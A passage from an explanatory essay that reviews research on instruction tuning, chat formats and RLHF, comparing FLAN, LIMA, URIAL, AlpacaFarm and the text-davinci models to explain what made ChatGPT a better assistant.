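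A simplified example with invented numbers shows why training on answers can then be enough. Suppose that a base model, when asked for career ideas, would write more exercises 99% of the time, a suitable list of ideas 1% of the time, and a recipe 0.01% of the time. If training that includes no requests for career ideas makes anything resembling an assistant's answer 1,000 times as likely relative to the rest, the list ends up with about 90% of the probability and the recipe with about 1%.

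Training on the requests as well as the answers still helped. An and colleagues measured what share of the requirements in a prompt each model met. Llama 3.1 met 36% untuned, 69% after training on Alpaca's answers alone, and 77% after training on both requests and answers. Across the four base models, training on answers alone produced between 80% and 90% of the gain from training on both. One prompt asked for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The model trained on answers alone put the keywords before the questions and separated the keywords with commas.

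Neither study used a task collection, but the mechanism suggests that training on one-word labels without the requests would raise the probability of "yes", "no" and "positive". The base model could still pick the most suitable of these for a request about a career, but none would be useful, and training would not have made the good list more likely. FLAN's training differs because it included the requests, so the model could learn that labels belong to classification prompts. It also included some longer answers, such as summaries.

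These results may not fully apply to the models of 2021. The base models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers may have included instruction data in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo partly because its developers had not intentionally included such data. GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT may have needed more help from fine-tuning.

### Training on a single kind of request

If the answers matter most, we might expect a model trained only on poems to answer everything in verse. Hewitt and colleagues tested this idea by tuning models on five narrow datasets of 374 to 1,000 items each, again comparing each model with a copy tuned on LIMA.

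| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems gave a prose explanation when asked how the US states got their names. The narrow training mostly affected answers to requests that resembled the training data, and on other requests the models behaved like rough general assistants. Four of the five narrowly trained models were far better than the untuned model but much worse than the copy tuned on LIMA's varied requests.

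This makes FLAN's weakness harder to explain. If training on poems can produce a rough assistant, training on hundreds of thousands of varied academic items should too. In one sense it did, since OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-3 higher after FLAN training. But the chess model almost always replied with a chess game, whatever the request. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games nearly always open with one of a few moves, so the model learns to start the same way every time. Classification labels are just as predictable, which suggests that a task collection containing them could hold a model back in a similar way.

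The other detail comes from the model trained on maths problems, where each answer in the training data ended with four hash signs and a number. On unrelated requests the model wrote ordinary prose, but it often added the hash signs and a number at the end. A habit of stopping after a few words could spread from FLAN's tasks to open-ended requests in the same way, though the study did not test this.

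### How many examples, and how good

Zhou and colleagues ran the best-known test of how many examples instruction tuning needs. To make their model, LIMA, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples with the ordinary supervised loss. They took 750 from online forums and how-to guides, wrote 200 themselves in a consistent tone, and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, whose answers they lightly edited to match the others. On 300 new prompts, people judged LIMA's answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003, the late InstructGPT model, in 65% of cases, and as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43%.

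The researchers then varied the data for a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness. They made three comparisons:

- **Diversity:** 2,000 well-answered questions from the Stack Exchange forums, on many subjects, gave better results than 2,000 equally polished wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions.
- **Quality:** the same number of Stack Exchange answers without filters for quality and style gave worse results than the filtered ones.
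- **Quantity:** repeatedly doubling the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples did not improve the answers.

These experiments support both halves of the data explanation, since varied requests and good answers each helped when the other was present. The quantity result applies only above 2,000 examples from one source, where new examples may have added little variety. Wei and colleagues added whole new clusters of tasks, and performance had not reached a plateau.

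LIMA and InstructGPT also trained on similar amounts of demonstration text, although LIMA had only 1,000 examples and InstructGPT had 12,725. LIMA's examples contain roughly 750,000 tokens, including the prompts. The answers in InstructGPT's demonstrations averaged 38 tokens when contractors wrote the request and 88 when customers did, or about 555,000 tokens in total. The 896,000 FLAN examples that OpenAI used would contain nearly 28 million tokens of answers if they were as long as those in the Tülu team's sample of FLAN V2.

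An and colleagues' results support the view that quality matters more than the number of examples. For all four base models, GPT-4 scored the version tuned on LIMA above the one tuned on Dolly, which has 15 times as many examples. The students found 96% of the Dolly-tuned Llama's answers acceptable, against 93% for the LIMA-tuned version, so tuning on Dolly may produce answers that are adequate but less impressive.

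An and colleagues provide better evidence about the answers by changing only the answers and leaving the requests alone. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model rewrite the answers in Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA to be clearer, better organised and friendlier. GPT-4 substantially preferred models trained on the rewritten versions of Dolly and LIMA to models trained on the originals. Alpaca was the exception, probably because GPT-4 had written its original answers. Since the requests were identical, the gains came from the answers. They may not come from tone and layout alone, because a strong chat model can also correct or add to what it rewrites. The rewriting model's style also comes partly from its own training on human feedback.

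LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no multi-turn dialogues, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns of live conversation. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The test covered only ten conversations, but the change is large. Thirty dialogues can't have taught the model much about the world, so they probably drew out an ability it already had.

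Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which form of answer to use. Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) showed the limits of this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, where they trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of facts, coding and problem-solving, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training data covered that kind of task.

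This is a reason to be cautious about every win rate in this debate, because raters may reward style when they mean to reward substance. The concern is weaker for OpenAI's comparison of FLAN with its own SFT model, as both started from the same GPT-3 and so had the same knowledge. If fine-tuning mainly changes how a model presents what it knows, we should expect the two to differ mainly in presentation. That difference can still matter to a user, since a one-word reply to a request for advice is useless however much the model knows.

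### What length leaves unexplained

OpenAI's demonstrations were not much longer than FLAN's answers. They averaged about 44 tokens (combining the averages of 38 and 88), against 31 for FLAN V2, and the median for contractor-written requests was only 18. These counts are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI used an earlier version of FLAN and the two teams' models split text into tokens differently. Still, a difference of about 13 tokens is unlikely to explain why contractors preferred the SFT model to the FLAN-tuned one 70.2% of the time. The averages also don't show how well each answer's length fit its request. Contractors chose the length to suit a particular request, and 18 tokens can be enough to answer a simple question completely.

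The other candidates are knowing when to stop, completeness, tone, and the user's intent. The evidence on stopping is the most direct. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three simple rules by hand and combined them with the untuned Llama-2, without any training. For each possible next token w after the text x, the combined model uses

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x)

The first rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer. The second penalises tokens already in the answer. The third raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular tokens throughout the answer. For example, it makes "I" and "We" less likely, because the base model often began mistaken refusals with them. With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned Llama-2, about the same as the best narrowly trained model. Without the first rule, it won 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either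 of the other rules caused.

A base model tends to run on, whereas a model trained on labels tends to stop too soon. Wei and colleagues' paper includes a story about a carrot that FLAN wrote, but to get it they set a minimum length of 150, sampled 16 outputs and chose the most probable one. FLAN could write a story, but they had to keep it from stopping early. This single example doesn't show how often FLAN ended its answers to open-ended requests too soon.

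In Wang, Li and colleagues' mixing study, the model tuned on T0's prompts trailed the Alpaca-tuned model far more on completeness than on logical correctness. An and colleagues measured completeness more strictly, by checking separately whether a response met each requirement in the prompt, but they did not apply this measure to a model tuned on a task collection.

The effect of tone is harder to isolate. *Becoming self-instruct* (2023) proposes treating tone as a matter of format and scoring it separately from knowledge. An and colleagues' rewritten answers show that tone, clarity and structure matter together, but not how much each contributes. Zhou and colleagues wrote their 200 examples in a uniform style, usually acknowledging the question before answering it, and found in early trials that this consistency helped.

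The value of pairing requests with answers is easier to see when an assistant must also learn which requests to refuse. An and colleagues added 500 refusals to 1,000 answers from Alpaca, leaving out the harmful requests that had prompted the refusals. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained on these answers alone refused 88% of harmful requests, compared with 92% for a copy also trained on the requests. With the 2-billion-parameter version, the figures were 45% and 90%. The larger model could usually infer from the refusals which requests to refuse, while the smaller one needed to see examples of those requests.

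Researchers know least about intent, which OpenAI's contractors had to judge when a customer's request was vague. Most of these tests use clear, self-contained instructions, so they are of little use for judging whether a model can tell what someone wants from an incomplete prompt. None of the studies paired FLAN's requests with full, assistant-style answers. LIMA's 50 edited academic items come closest, but they are too few, and too mixed in with its other examples, to show how much of FLAN's weakness lay in its requests and how much in its answers.

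## How far the chat format goes by itself

Studies that compared datasets mostly used the same format for the training text, and the Tülu team's FLAN-tuned model was a poor assistant even in a chat format. To measure the format's effect, researchers have to change it while keeping the data constant, or prompt a base model in that format without further training.

People use "chat format" to mean three things. The first is a prompt that shows a base model how a helpful assistant behaves, which changes the text the model continues but not its parameters. The second is the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, which mean almost nothing to a base model until training links them to a way of answering. The third is training on conversations of several turns, which changes the parameters so that later replies take account of earlier ones.

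### A prompt that shows an assistant at work

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so after a transcript in which an expert patiently answers questions, it will most likely write another patient answer. In late 2021, soon after FLAN and T0 appeared, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this to make base models of up to 52 billion parameters act as an assistant (Askell, Bai et al., 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). They placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's message. Two of the researchers wrote these conversations without trying to optimise them. The software ended a reply when the model wrote the label that introduces the human's next turn.

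The prompt made the models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies in about 200 test cases. None of the prompt's 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the "personality" in the prompt, which fits Schulman's view that a coherent character helps a model generalize. The models were trained on web text that predates ChatGPT, so they can't have learned the assistant role from its transcripts, as newer base models might have.

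Askell and colleagues left models without a prompt out of their human ratings because these models were very unlikely to keep to the dialogue or stop at the right point. So the prompt was necessary for a usable conversation, but the study did not measure its effect on the quality of the answers.

A long prompt takes up space and computation in every conversation. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text would not have the same effect as showing it to the model. A model that reads a list of the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list does not expect 64 at the start of a new text. Askell and colleagues therefore used a method they called context distillation, which lowers

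loss = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predictions of the model in training differ from those the original makes when given the prompt. Training makes the model behave as if the 14 conversations came before every input. Distillation lost little, since contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

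Context distillation is also limited, because it can at best match the original model with its prompt, as *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out. Askell and colleagues expected prompting itself to be limited, because it may only lead a model to imitate some blend of its training text. Such a model might imply that it can book a flight, because people who help with travel can.

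### URIAL and the tokens that tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, asked how much of a tuned model's answer its base model would have written anyway. They had the tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position "unshifted" if the token ranked first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

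In one example, Llama-2-Chat describes Superman's creators as two American comic book "artists and writers". After "comic book", it gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%. "Artists" ranked third in the base model, so the position counts as marginal.

Across 1,000 test questions, 77.7% of the positions in Llama-2-Chat's answers were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. In all three pairs of models examined, including two tuned with supervised fine-tuning alone, 5% to 8% of positions were shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and they clustered at the start of the answer. Names, dates and measurements usually fell at unshifted positions.

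These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in practice, because the test has the base model predict each token from the tuned model's preceding text, not its own. If the two agreed at 77.7% of positions independently, the base model would reproduce the tuned model's first ten tokens only about 8% of the time, and the real figure is probably lower because disagreements cluster at the start. After a wrong opening, the base model can go on to write another exam question instead of an answer. The analysis is strong evidence that the base model holds most of the content, but weaker evidence that tuning contributes little.

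Lin and colleagues then tried to supply the missing style with a prompt alone, a method they named URIAL. The prompt describes a helpful, honest assistant and gives three fixed examples, for a total of 1,011 tokens. The first example lists types of renewable energy, the second advises a detective on questioning a suspect lawfully, and the third declines to help torture a friend who stole money. All three answers greet the user, and the first two use numbered points and end by offering more help.

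GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored safety. The table gives the average of the six scores. The "bare layout" column shows scores for the base model with only labels around the question.

| Base model | Bare layout | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
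| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

People who compared 100 pairs of answers rated 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70B pairs as ties. In the remaining pairs, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model.

The style of the examples mattered a great deal. With plainly worded examples, which Lin and colleagues considered typical of datasets such as the FLAN collection, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18, and its answers averaged 87 words instead of URIAL's 200. URIAL also added the description of the assistant, so the style of the examples may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that examples in the style of a task collection do little to make a model act like an assistant, even when the model only reads them in its prompt.

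### The reply to URIAL

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, where each item has an opening question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. Only 8% of Lin and colleagues' test questions had come from MT-Bench. The table shows five of the nine base models that Zhao and colleagues compared with their developers' tuned versions.

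| Base model | Opening question, URIAL | Opening question, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on the opening question only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. Across all nine models, it trailed the tuned versions by an average of 0.84 points on the opening question and 2.04 on the follow-up. Even the base version of GPT-4 fell to 5.04 on follow-ups.

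Part of URIAL's success also came from how the researchers generated text. With the most probable token chosen at each step and a penalty on repeated tokens, the base model Mistral-7B v0.2 scored about 6.5 on MT-Bench's opening questions without any examples. URIAL raised this to 7.0, while the tuned version scored 8.1. Llama-3.1-8B went from 6.25 to 6.95, against 8.27 for its tuned version. The prompt closed about a third of the gap on these two models, much less than Lin and colleagues' scores suggest. Lin and colleagues scored engagement and safety separately, and URIAL's examples demonstrate both directly, whereas MT-Bench includes mathematics and coding, where they found URIAL weak.

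Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the prompt separately. Removing the description of the assistant made no clear difference, so the effect came from the examples. With Mistral, example answers without their questions scored 6.94, almost the same as the complete examples. When the researchers paired each question with the wrong answer, the score fell to 5.04. Like the response-tuning studies, these results suggest that the effect comes from the form of the answers, provided that nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

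### What the turn markers do

A chat template is the set of turn markers that lets software detect where a reply ends and lets the model tell the user's words from its own. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested what else the template does by giving five tuned models the same requests with and without it.

One study measured how much a model's answers to the same request varied with and without the chat template, across nine tasks such as completing a story or recommending a book. The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When the researchers asked one model for a random news item 1,024 times, the items were overwhelmingly science stories with the template, but also included sport, health and politics without it. Replacing the template's special tokens with invented ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored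 only some of the variety.

The template also reduced the entropy of the next-token predictions, meaning that the model put more of its probability on fewer tokens. At this level, having a consistent character means that the first few words become more predictable and the rest of the answer follows from them. This helps users who want reliable behaviour, but makes the model worse at tasks that need variety, such as writing ten different story openings.

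To see whether the markers improve the answers, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same data, once with the template and once with plain requests. They also tested the template-trained model without its template.

| Model | Arithmetic word problems | Following checkable instructions | MMLU | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 26.2% | 18.0% | 54.1% | 25.6% |
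| Trained and tested with the template | 39.4% | 30.9% | 48.7% | 16.5% |
| Trained with the template, tested without | 23.9% | 16.5% | 48.8% | 30.5% |
| Trained and tested on plain requests | 43.6% | 31.4% | 51.0% | 12.8% |

Without its markers, the template-trained model did arithmetic and followed instructions about as badly as a model with no tuning. It had learned to produce the trained behaviour only when the markers were present. The model trained on plain requests didn't need markers and did at least as well on both tests, though coding was an exception.

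On AlpacaEval's open-ended questions, the model trained on plain requests also beat the one trained with the template. The template-trained model did worse when its template was removed. A reward model judged the answers and picked the best of up to 32 attempts, which favours models with varied output. Lower variety can't explain why the template-trained model did worse without its markers, because removing them increased its variety. The experiment covered only one small model from 2024, but in it, using the same layout in training and in use mattered, and there was no sign that the markers themselves improved answers.

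Schulman guessed that an earlier instruct model would have come close to ChatGPT in a chat wrapper. Developers had trained that kind of model largely on plain requests, so the wrapper's different layout could have somewhat reduced the quality of its responses. However, Yun and colleagues tested only the opposite change in layout, and a capable model may cope well with an unfamiliar one.

### A follow-up question

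*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, contains a good example of what a model must do in a conversation. A user asks for five famous paintings and ways to turn them into interactive experiences for children. The model suggests Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* first, Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory* second, and then three more. The user replies, "Write a concrete plan for your second example. Include budget estimates."

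The request makes sense only with the earlier reply, because the model has to find its own list, count to the second item, remember that the plan is for children, and write something new about Dalí. One assistant did this, and its plan included a $5,000 budget and a set of objectives. But GPT-4, acting as judge, looked up the second item in a rival assistant's list and marked the plan down as a result.

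Academic task collections train parts of this ability. Reading comprehension tasks train a model to find information in a passage, and some FLAN models were also trained to work out what a pronoun refers to. But these tasks use text that the model didn't write, and the answer is usually a phrase from it or a choice from a list. They don't require the model to develop an idea it has just proposed. A FLAN model might reply to the Dalí request with "The Persistence of Memory", which correctly identifies "your second example" but is useless as a plan.

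### Training on one turn or several

Many open models of 2023 and 2024 were trained only on single requests, so their MT-Bench scores give a rough idea of what they missed by not training on multi-turn conversations. The scores for the 7-billion-parameter models come from *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024), and those for the 13-billion-parameter models come from *Orca 2* (2023).

| Model | Conversations in training | Opening question | Follow-up |
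|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled Alpaca, 7B | none | 6.65 | 2.89 |
| Recycled WizardLM, 7B | none | 6.54 | 4.59 |
| Vicuna, 7B | yes | 6.57 | 5.59 |
| Orca 2, 13B | none | 6.69 | 5.60 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 13B | yes | 7.17 | 6.11 |

The three smaller models scored almost equally on opening questions, but Vicuna, which was trained on conversations, did much better on follow-ups. The kind of single-turn data matters as well, since two models trained without any conversations still differ by 1.7 points. The Orca 2 paper attributes its model's drop of about 1.1 points on follow-ups to the lack of conversations in its training data, but Llama-2-Chat, which was trained on conversations, dropped by the same amount, so follow-ups are probably harder in general.

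Zhao and colleagues found more direct evidence of this when they compared prompting with fine-tuning, using up to 4,000 single-turn examples from one dataset. As they put more examples in the prompt, scores on follow-ups fell, eventually below the untuned model's. Fine-tuning on the same kind of examples raised these scores and brought Mistral-7B close to its official tuned version. Putting two-turn examples in the prompt also helped, raising Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44 but Mistral's only from 5.55 to 5.68. A model can therefore learn to converse better from single-turn data, although LIMA's improvement after 30 added dialogues suggests that including a few conversations is more efficient.

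Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *TurnWise* with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a newer OLMo model. They added synthetic conversations of two to eight user turns to training data that was mostly single-turn. They then had GPT-4.1 compare a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to the same request asked alone. A score below 50% means the conversation made the model's replies worse. The AlpacaEval column shows length-corrected results on single requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

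| Training | Reply in conversation beats standalone reply | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, mostly single-turn | 30.1% | 23.9% | 66.7% |
| The same, plus 10,000 conversations | 42.9% | 25.1% | 61.4% |
| DPO, single-turn comparisons only | 35.0% | 42.8% | 68.0% |
| The same, plus 20,000 conversations | 44.2% | 44.7% | 68.0% |

The added conversations made a difference of 13 points within a conversation after supervised fine-tuning and 9 after DPO, but only one or two points on single requests. Supervised fine-tuning on the conversations also lowered the model's MMLU score by five points, and Graf and colleagues suspect the quality of the models that generated the data caused the drop. The final requests in the test all make sense alone, so it measures whether earlier turns make a model's answers worse. It doesn't include requests that depend on earlier turns, like the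 one about the second painting.

Other studies found smaller benefits or none. *AIR* (2025) reports that comparisons collected within conversations brought a marginal gain on MT-Bench follow-ups and none on single-turn tests. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning one small model on single-turn data and another on multi-turn data, and the multi-turn data lowered scores on multi-turn tests. That study covered calls to software tools, and the researchers thought the quality of the recorded sessions might matter more than their number.

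### Ease of use and quality of answers

Wrapping a base model in a dialogue format did not make it nearly as good as a tuned model, which suggests that the format was not the main reason for ChatGPT's success. The wrapped model came closest on single questions that reward a friendly, well-organised reply. On MT-Bench, the wrapper closed about a third of the gap between the base and tuned models on opening questions, but little or none of it on follow-ups. Similarly, OpenAI's contractors had earlier preferred InstructGPT to a carefully prompted GPT-3.

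The chat format better explains why ChatGPT was easy to use. GPT-3 users had to find a good prompt, whereas ChatGPT users could type a vague question, read the answer and ask for a change, so the first answer mattered less. Training on conversations improves how a model handles these follow-up requests. The standard benchmarks of 2022 consisted of single questions and so didn't measure this, which may be why Schulman saw so little difference on them between ChatGPT and its predecessors.

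A chat template would have marked where FLAN's replies start and stop, but it would not have made them fuller. That would have required replacing some of the tasks with conversations whose answers came from people or models writing as assistants, which changes the data as well as the format. None of these experiments separates the effect of the format from the effect of the data as Schulman's argument requires. Doing so would mean paying one group of contractors to answer standalone requests and another to answer the same requests within dialogues, then training a model on each set.

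## What reinforcement learning added

On the win rates in OpenAI's 2022 comparison, reinforcement learning accounts for about half of InstructGPT's lead over a FLAN-tuned GPT-3. OpenAI changed the mix of requests at the same stage, however, so part of that share probably belongs to better data. Later experiments added feedback and changed less else. The supervised data can be a task collection or open-ended requests, and a developer can stop there or go on to train on comparisons. OpenAI's models cover three of the four combinations:

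| Supervised data | No further training | Then training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Task collection | GPT-3 tuned on FLAN or T0 | no published OpenAI result |
| Open-ended requests | OpenAI's SFT model | InstructGPT, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT |

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI trained the models it called InstructGPT in different ways. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes how the last two were trained, citing an index of models that OpenAI published for researchers. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model-written samples with high scores. It made text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, with PPO and a reward model. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites the same index and adds that text-davinci-003 was the only model in the instruct series to use PPO. Because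 text-davinci-002 already worked very well without PPO, some people questioned how much reinforcement learning mattered.

But text-davinci-002 also learned from human feedback. Dubois and colleagues describe an OpenAI method called FeedME, in which human raters score the model's own answers and the model then trains on those that scored 7 out of 7, using the ordinary supervised loss. Scale AI's account of text-davinci-002 matches this description. The model falls between the two columns of the table because it learned from human ratings of its own answers, but only from the answers rated highest.

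The measured differences between the two models are modest. In the Self-Instruct evaluation, raters accepted 83% of text-davinci-002's answers and 88% of text-davinci-003's. This measure does not capture improvement among answers that were already acceptable. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) found that text-davinci-003 performed about as well as text-davinci-002 on most academic tasks and worse on two. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Jan Leike of OpenAI wrote at the release that the new model got higher ratings from people "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model.

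Scale AI, which supplied human feedback to OpenAI and so was not a neutral judge, found a larger gain when the prompt contained no examples. Asked to sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002. With four labelled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was more accurate, at 91.6% to 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. A few examples could therefore provide most of what text-davinci-003 gained on this task. The newer model also handled rhyme and metre better. Its outputs were about 65% longer on the same prompts, and its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002.

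The Decoder printed a pair of answers that gives an idea of what the extra words contained. A user planning a web application asks which backend frameworks are available and what their pros and cons are. The older model names three frameworks, says that each has its own pros and cons, and advises choosing one that fits. The newer model lists three and gives the advantages and drawbacks of each. Its answer is much longer, but only it answers the question. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models, so PPO may not account for all of the difference.

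### Models that copied a model trained on feedback

In 2023, several groups built passable assistants with supervised fine-tuning alone. Alpaca was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, and Vicuna on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* classes both as imitations of proprietary models and notes that Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. These assistants do not show that reinforcement learning was unnecessary, because text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT had themselves been trained with it.

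Alpaca and Vicuna were fine-tuned on answers from models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The supervised loss is lowest when the student gives each answer the same probability as its teacher does, and feedback had already shifted the teacher's probabilities towards answers that people preferred. If feedback has raised a teacher's share of sound answers from 20% to 65%, as in the earlier invented example, then 65% of the answers in the student's training data are sound. The student's developers never train a reward model or run PPO, but human comparisons have still shaped much of what it learns. Alpaca and Vicuna therefore show that supervised fine-tuning can pass on the results of feedback cheaply, but they are poor evidence that demonstrations could have produced those results without feedback.

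In two results already described, the training answers did not come from a model trained on feedback. GPT-3 gave acceptable answers 64% of the time after being tuned on instructions and answers it had written itself. LIMA, whose training answers came almost entirely from people, was often as good as text-davinci-003. Supervised training on open-ended requests can therefore achieve a lot on its own.

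### The same model before and after feedback

Dubois and colleagues avoided the main flaw in OpenAI's study in their experiments with AlpacaFarm, a test bed for methods of learning from comparisons. They split the Alpaca data into separate portions for each stage, so the supervised model, the reward model and PPO all learned from the same kind of request. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 demonstrations, then had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Sixteen crowdworkers, chosen because they agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 70% of the time, picked the better answer in each pair, for about $3,000 in total. PPO used 20,000 further instructions without answers.

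The researchers tried several ways of using the comparisons:

- Best-of-n sampling leaves the SFT model as it is. The model writes n answers to a request, and the user receives the one with the highest reward-model score.
- Expert iteration fine-tunes the SFT model on answers that best-of-n sampling has selected.
- Binary FeedME, a simplified version of OpenAI's method, fine-tunes it on the preferred answer in each pair and ignores the other.

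They then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003. The "people" column below uses human judgements for both training and testing. The "simulated" column instead uses judgements from language models prompted to act like a varied group of annotators. The errors are about 1 to 2 points.

| Model | Uses comparisons | Uses reinforcement learning | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, people |
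|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned LLaMA | no | no | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| SFT, 10,000 demonstrations | no | no | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT, 52,000 demonstrations | no | no | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Binary FeedME | yes | no | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Expert iteration | yes | no | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1024 | yes | no | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Direct preference optimization | yes | no | 46.8% | not tested |
| PPO | yes | yes | 46.8% | 55.1% |

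In the human column, supervised fine-tuning raised the win rate by 38 points and PPO added 11 more. On the log-odds scale, supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 85% of the total gain. PPO added the other 0.43, less than half of InstructGPT's 1.02 gain over OpenAI's SFT model. This fits the suspicion that OpenAI's figure includes some benefit from its customers' requests, but AlpacaFarm's much smaller model and fewer comparisons may also explain the difference.

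However, the 85% figure greatly overstates the contribution of supervised training alone. The Alpaca demonstrations came from text-davinci-003, the same model that the trained models were compared against. A perfect copy would win half of its comparisons, and the SFT model came close at 44.3%. Much of the "supervised" gain therefore came indirectly from the human feedback used to train text-davinci-003. PPO took the model slightly past text-davinci-003, which more imitation was unlikely to do, and raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 52,000 brought no gain with human judges.

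The comparison with ChatGPT, which won only 52.9% with the same judges, makes the PPO result look better than it is. The researchers had prompted ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and the crowdworkers liked long answers. On AlpacaEval, a similar test, ChatGPT without the limit won 89% against text-davinci-003, while the PPO model won 44%. More optimization didn't always help, either. When the reward model was trained on human comparisons, the PPO model's win rate rose at first as its reward scores increased, then fell as the scores kept rising.

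### Comparisons without reinforcement learning

RLHF adds a new kind of data, comparisons between answers, and a new training algorithm. Best-of-1024 sampling helps separate their effects because it involves no further training once the reward model is trained. In human evaluation, it achieved about 60% of PPO's log-odds gain over the SFT model, and 16 samples did as well as 1,024, with a win rate of 51%. The reward model was therefore quite useful even without PPO. PPO's practical advantage is that the finished model has to write only one answer per prompt.

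Fine-tuning on the best answers gained little or nothing. In AlpacaFarm, Binary FeedME, which trains on the preferred answer in each pair, left the model no better and perhaps worse. The preferred answer may still be poor, and the method ignores the information in the rejected one. OpenAI's version kept only top-rated answers, so AlpacaFarm's result doesn't show that text-davinci-002's recipe failed. Expert iteration, which trains on the answers selected by best-of-n sampling, also gained little (45.7% against 44.3%), even though best-of-n sampling itself worked. Schulman expected several rounds of human editing to come close to RLHF. Expert iteration did not come close, but it used a single round of automatic selection, which is a weaker procedure.

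Direct preference optimization, the DPO used to train Olmo 3, learns from both answers in each pair and still needs no reinforcement learning. The method follows from the earlier formula for the ideal result of RLHF. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( p_RL(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) depends on the request but not on the answer. The reward model's training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same request, so c(x) cancels. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

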